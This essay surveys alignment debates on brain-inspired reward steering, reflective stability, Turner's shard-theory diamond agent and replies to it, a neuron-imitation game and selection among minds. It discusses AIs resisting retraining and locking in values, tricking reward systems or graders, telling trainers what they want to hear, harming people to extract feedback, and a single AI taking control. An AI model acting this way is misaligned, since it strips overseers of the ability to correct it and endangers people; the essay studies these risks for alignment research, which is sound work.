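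Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed version of this picture. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during an animal's life, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) finds support for the division in maps of brain cells. Old structures deep in the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brain stem, have the greatest variety of nerve cells, while the cortex has far more cells, arranged in repeated modules. We would expect this if the old structures contain many specific instructions and the cortex runs a general method of learning, but it doesn't show how well the two subsystems are aligned.

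The idea is attractive for AI because people supervising a superhuman system would be in a position like that of the older brain structures. The hypothalamus can't read a menu, yet when the body needs food, the cortex books a table. If we understood how older structures control and train newer ones, we might be able to copy the method. One commenter on *The AI alignment problem has already been solved*, an earlier discussion of the same idea, suggests part of the answer. Homework may be unpleasant, but the thought "I am doing my homework" can be rewarding, so old reward circuits can support a plan they could never have produced. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes lists a related plan to work out how human social instincts operate and put something like them into an AI's reward function.

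The first version of TekhneMakre's post introduces the idea with a second analogy, in which human young stay dependent for so long that females have to win the loyalty of males to get help raising them. This is a weaker guide to how a less capable mind can direct a more capable one, because the two sexes are about equally intelligent. The rewritten version begins with the problem that aligning a superhuman general AI is very difficult and people have no such system to study, only narrow superhuman systems and human-level general intelligences. Readers therefore know why brains might be relevant before they reach the claim about the neocortex.

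A commenter on Byrnes's *Inner alignment in the brain*, another post about the same picture, objected that a much stronger neocortex could probably trick the older structures to get more reward or to avoid further changes to itself. Byrnes shared the worry and expected that, without careful effort, the learning part would at some point become clever enough to lock in whatever values it then had.

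A mild version of this already happens when people whose hunger keeps defeating their plans take semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brain stem. They are using their planning to turn down a signal that used to direct it. Whether that is a failure of alignment depends on which part of the brain we side with. One commenter on *The AI alignment problem has already been solved* identifies with the urges and regards the verbal planner as something like a parasite. Another holds that all motives, including noble ones, start in the older brain. If so, the drug helps one old signal overrule another.

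Another objection in that discussion is that brain structure changed so slowly that rare failures had many generations to appear, while AI developers under competitive pressure won't wait that long. The older brain also didn't design the newer one, so it left no record of what worked.

TekhneMakre's premise that people have no superhuman general intelligence to study probably dates from early 2023, judging by the order of the posts. It holds less well at the end of 2026, when the strongest AI systems outdo human specialists at many kinds of intellectual work. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that today's language models are still not general intelligences, because good test results hide large gaps in planning and acting alone over long periods. AI agents have been closing those gaps quickly. Researchers still have no system to study that surpasses people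 at everything, including at recognising when it is being tested. But they no longer have to rely on the brain as a stand-in for capable AI. They can run experiments on models that nobody can run on a brain, such as giving two copies opposite beliefs about their grader and counting the promises each one breaks.

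## Whether values survive reflection and self-improvement

An AI that can redesign itself has a reason to keep its current values, because it uses those values to judge any change. A mother who refuses a pill that would end her love for her children has the same reason. This reasoning applies only to changes that the agent foresees, understands and can refuse. It also depends on the agent having settled values to judge them by.

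### What lasts in a mind that keeps changing

In a short post of 2024, TsviBT complained that people in AI alignment treat reflective stability as a matter of guarantees or ideal rationality, and miss a simpler problem underneath. The argument has six steps:

1. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
2. That source involves deep change in the mind.
3. A lot of deep change means that the mind's pursuit of its goals acts strongly on everything, including its own parts.
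4. Under that pressure, no property, architecture or constraint lasts unless it has to.
5. So anyone who wants a property to last, such as the machine's not killing everyone, must know what kind of thing lasts in such a mind, and most things don't.
6. The elements that go on shaping the mind's goals must do so in a way that actively keeps them in place.

A rough comparison is a firm that constantly reorganises. If each reorganisation has a 1 per cent chance of dropping the rule that large payments need two signatures, the rule has about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting through 500 of them. If an auditor notices and restores the rule 95 per cent of the times it is dropped, that chance rises to about 78 per cent. But the auditor's job also has to survive the reorganisations, which is why the sixth step requires elements that sustain themselves.

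The argument depends mostly on "deep change". TsviBT explains it with a Bayesian reasoner, a program that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Its beliefs change but the rule for adjusting them doesn't, so the rule looks like a stable core. TsviBT expects a growing mind to overturn even that rule, thoroughly and pretty soon. The program might rewrite itself until the hypotheses it actually uses are no longer the items its code labels "hypotheses". A safety check that read the labelled list would still run, but its operators would learn nothing useful from it.

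TsviBT admits exceptions. The mathematics of probability constrains every mind, and nobody can know what is in a cupboard without looking. Such limits are hard to turn into firm predictions, though, because even a person with closed eyes can learn by working out the consequences of what they already know. TsviBT also guesses that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable. This is a large concession, but it leaves open what the stable thing will be and whether anyone can choose it in advance.

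One reader found the second and third steps too unclear to analyse, and the third needs more support. A mind could change deeply in one area without any strong force acting on the rest of it, as when a student learns to think in proofs. Another reader doubted that a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. A third pointed out that energy and wiring are limited, which favours minds made of separate modules, much as large animals are made of many cells rather than a single huge one. TsviBT suspected that explaining an agent by the smaller agents inside it only postpones the question, like explaining how a car moves by describing each wheel as a little car.

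A reader who accepted the argument thought that most current alignment work avoids the problem by assuming that people will stay in charge of how an AI updates itself. This outside check can work as long as those people understand the updates they approve.

### How a diamond-loving AI might guard itself

Alex Turner is much more hopeful. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he describes how fairly ordinary training could produce an AI that still makes lots of diamonds after it becomes far smarter than people. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are simpler, and the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone along the way. He presents the story as a template he finds plausible, with many invented details.

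He relies on shard theory, which treats a trained mind as a collection of learned influences on decisions, or shards, each active in certain contexts. Training starts from a network that has learned to predict large amounts of data about the world and so already has a concept of diamonds. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

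The trainers then reward the robot for approaching a diamond. A robot with the rule "go to shiny things" would earn the same reward, so they replace the diamond with a shiny white object, a sapphire or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching the replacement. "Diamond" is then the robot's simplest active concept that separates the rewards from the penalties, and Turner expects training to attach the behaviour to it. At this stage the robot knows nothing about its training, so it can't fake an interest in diamonds to protect some other aim.

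The trainers then set harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, each with a diamond and a reward at the end. Shards for power, games and human approval also form, but the diamond shard grows most because diamonds are present every time. The trainers also offer gambles, penalising the agent for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five. The gamble averages 2.5 diamonds, so this pushes the agent towards maximising the expected number of diamonds.

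The agent becomes reflective because it needs to predict its own behaviour. Turner compares the agent to a person who wants pretzels only when she can see a bag of them. If she plans to walk past the bag on her way out of the house, she will mispredict her evening unless she knows this about herself. An agent that learns which situations activate which shards can also learn how further training would alter those shards. If diamonds still dominate its decisions, it will reject plans that would make it care less about diamonds.

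The agent now has an alignment problem of its own, but it has advantages that human engineers lack. It can read and edit its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and compare itself with saved earlier versions. Turner suggests that it could try each update on a copy cut off from the outside world, while several copies of its current version watch. If the update changes the test copy in ways they can't interpret, the agent skips the update. It can also set tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values drift.

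The agent's remaining conflicts are between shards. For example, it might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Getting the 100 first and looking afterwards is better for both the shard for looking at diamonds and the shard for acquiring them. Turner calls this kind of agreement a values handshake, and expects the agent to end up with one stable utility function that leads to a great many diamonds.

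Turner's agent meets TsviBT's sixth condition, since its pull towards diamonds causes it to build the safeguards that preserve that pull. Turner and TsviBT disagree about whether such a pull would be in place before deep change begins. The safeguards can also miss drift, because the agent has to test for it using its current concepts. A test with mined diamonds would never reveal how the agent will treat stones made of carbon-14. Turner thinks the agent needs no exact definition because it will steer towards typical diamonds, but new physics can change which stones count as typical. He lists a similar worry himself, that an agent that believes it is a robot may discover that it is software spread across a server farm, and it is unclear what "near a diamond" would mean to it then. Rollback also works only if the drifted agent still wants to roll back.

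This story depends heavily on the order of events in training. Turner expected an agent to care only weakly about reward, because it would learn what reward is after it had come to care about diamonds. Højmark and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3 model count somewhat against this, since the grader's influence grew during training. But a language model has probably read about graders before its first reward, so o3 may not have formed its values in the order that Turner's robot would. One of Turner's commenters also doubted that early lessons would shape later ones as much in large networks, because training strengthens every explanation that fits. A diamond shard and a reward shard could then develop together.

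### Loud values and quiet ones

Nate Soares replied to Turner in October 2022. He thought that tasks hard enough to teach an AI to think would also reward aims that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond training could teach it to value glitter, cut stones and being close to diamonds as separate things. When the AI began to reflect, it would have to resolve the conflicts among these aims, and Soares thought the result would depend heavily on how it did so.

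Soares noted that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about himself might decide to care more about people he can't see, or less about people he can. Soares's other example is a person who loves mocking a rival group and feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but we can't infer from this which will remain once the person has thought it through.

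Turner replied that an agent which decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any proposed final values that didn't lead to diamonds. He agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and said the question needed more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. He thought the love of mockery would lose because it directly opposes kindness and empathy, which have more influence when a person reflects, whereas a shard for making staples would compete with the diamond shard only for materials. Those two shards could trade, since one kind of comet might suit staples and another diamonds.

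The reply is sound if diamonds dominate the agent's decisions at the time of the handshake, but Soares doubted that they would. One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to planning, perhaps curiosity or a drive for power, to influence reflection far more than they had influenced the agent's behaviour in the mazes. The agent might then treat its pull towards diamonds as a quirk to plan around, as many people treat an urge to eat ice cream on sight. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as another training task and rewarding the agent when it concludes in favour of diamonds. But by then the agent may know enough about its training to give the trainers the conclusion they want.

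The terms of the handshake also matter. Let the diamond shard have 40 per cent of the influence during reflection and a power shard 60 per cent, and let x be the share of resources that goes to diamonds. If the agent maximises the weighted sum

0.4x + 0.6(1 − x)

diamonds get nothing. If it maximises the weighted product

x^0.4 × (1 − x)^0.6

which is a standard bargaining rule, diamonds get 40 per cent. Turner's comets assume something like the second rule, and nothing in his training story makes the agent adopt it. He would count 40 per cent as a success, because he asked only for lots of diamonds. Soares pointed out that the original problem was to build an AI that definitely maximises them, as a test of whether anyone knows how to aim a mind at a chosen target.

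### Imitating an AI one neuron at a time

Turner hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, will show whether shards form as he describes. TekhneMakre's *Gamified narrow reverse imitation learning* proposes a way for many people to help with this kind of research. It reverses imitation learning by having a person imitate the AI, starting with a part as small as a single neuron.

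The organisers pick a neuron and show the player an input, such as a sentence. The player guesses the neuron's activation, the number it will produce when the network processes that input, and the score depends on how close the guess is. A player whose neuron responds to gemstones might guess at random for a while and then start giving high numbers to sentences about engagement rings. After mastering one neuron, players could move on to a connected one and gradually learn to imitate a larger piece of the network.

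In one variation TekhneMakre suggests, players could predict the output of a linear probe, a simple formula that reads one quantity off many neurons at once. This may help where single neurons mix unrelated meanings. Easier levels could show the activations of nearby neurons. In the easiest version, the player would only work out the weights that combine them, which TekhneMakre thinks is fine. Researchers could also use the scores to find out which neurons people can learn to imitate, and which ways of training a network produce more of them. The idea is attractive because players need no radical new ideas and little preparation. TekhneMakre had already found a post with basically the same idea.

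The game could also be used to check for drift, though the proposal isn't about values. Experienced players could return to their neurons after an update, and a sudden drop in their scores would show that something had changed. Steady scores would be less informative, because other parts of the network might now use the same neuron's output for a different purpose.

Ordinary imitation learning raises the harder question of whether an AI that copies how a person thinks would also copy how that person's values change. Suppose an AI answers every question as a particular teacher would at thirty. By fifty, she has raised children and buried a parent, and she thinks differently about duty. The AI has learned her answers at thirty, but these may provide little information about how she would revise them.

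In one LessWrong discussion, a sceptic granted that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person but doubted that it could capture how someone works out new things over weeks and months. The opposing view was that developers could have an AI imitate people over longer periods, or search a family of learning algorithms for the one that best matches a given person. If that worked, the copy would change as the person would, given the same experiences. But a system that holds a million conversations at once and never gets hungry would have different experiences, and could drift in directions the person never would. The copy would also inherit the person's weaknesses, so if great power would corrupt the person, it would probably corrupt the copy. TekhneMakre is more pessimistic, predicting that a very capable imitator would stop aiming at imitation.

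### When an AI's desires should stop changing

In August 2025 Steve Byrnes recast much of this dispute as a question of how long to let training shape an AI's desires. He imagines a future AI that learns roughly as the brain does, with one process that updates its beliefs about the world and another that updates what it wants, as when someone tries a new hobby and loves it.

The second process makes desires fit the reward more and more closely, including the reward's mistakes. If the reward depends on human feedback, the AI may come to favour kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Developers could stop the process early, but the AI would then keep the desires it had at that point, which may depend on accidents of its training. Byrnes also gives examples of AIs that stop the process themselves, including Turner's agent. People do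 something similar when they avoid trying cigarettes because they don't want to start craving them.

Byrnes considers an AI's wish to protect its desires a very strong default, but not inevitable. Plenty of people are glad their desires have changed over the decades and call it getting wiser. A cynic would say they had no choice and are trying to see the change in a good light.

His bigger worry about stopping early is that the concepts inside the frozen desires keep changing as the AI learns. He thinks people miss how bad this could be because they consult their own moral reactions when they ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", which makes the concept seem to extend to any case. An AI that has learned the concept without those reactions would have nothing comparable to consult.

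Some readers thought this underestimated existing AI. One said that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons well about unfamiliar moral cases, and argued that people get much of their morality from culture, which an AI can learn too. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine and credited their imitation of human writing, but he expects that influence to shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also thinks most strange scenarios are not really new to a model that has read a lot of science fiction, whereas the modern world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian.

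Byrnes sees a possible compromise in human compassion, though he offers no solution. On his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings from encounters with them, and mostly stops updating that skill when nobody is there. That may be why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though they would often gain from it. An AI might likewise need some desires that keep updating in the right circumstances and stay fixed otherwise, but somebody would still have to specify those circumstances.

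### Selection among minds

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published on LessWrong by the user lumpenspace on 30 April 2026, considers how competition between minds affects which goals last. It is about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The strong form of the thesis adds that giving a superintelligence a strange goal makes it no harder to build. lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open will tend to win. Even if this is right, the winners might not suit humans.

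Several readers answered that the thesis is about which minds someone could design, so it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to come out of a competition. Another reader objected to lumpenspace's suggestion that an agent clever enough to take over the world would notice that its goal was an accident of training. The agent might well notice and not care, just as people keep many values they know are accidents of evolution.

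The argument from competition applies most strongly to impatient agents. If one agent reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends some of its income on diamonds and grows by 9 per cent, the first will be about 2.5 times as rich after a century and more than 9,000 times as rich after a thousand years. But an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible in the long run can also reinvest everything, and make its diamonds once growth slows. Until then, it has almost no competitive disadvantage against an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake.

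Competition would also matter less if a single AI took control, as in Turner's story. lumpenspace replied that even a sole ruler must cope with expansion, errors and its own descendants, and cited the British Empire as a dominant power that stagnated and broke up. But Turner's agent, unlike the empire, could copy itself, test its successors against the original and restore itself from a backup. With its rivals gone, the main threat to its values would come from its own efforts to understand more.
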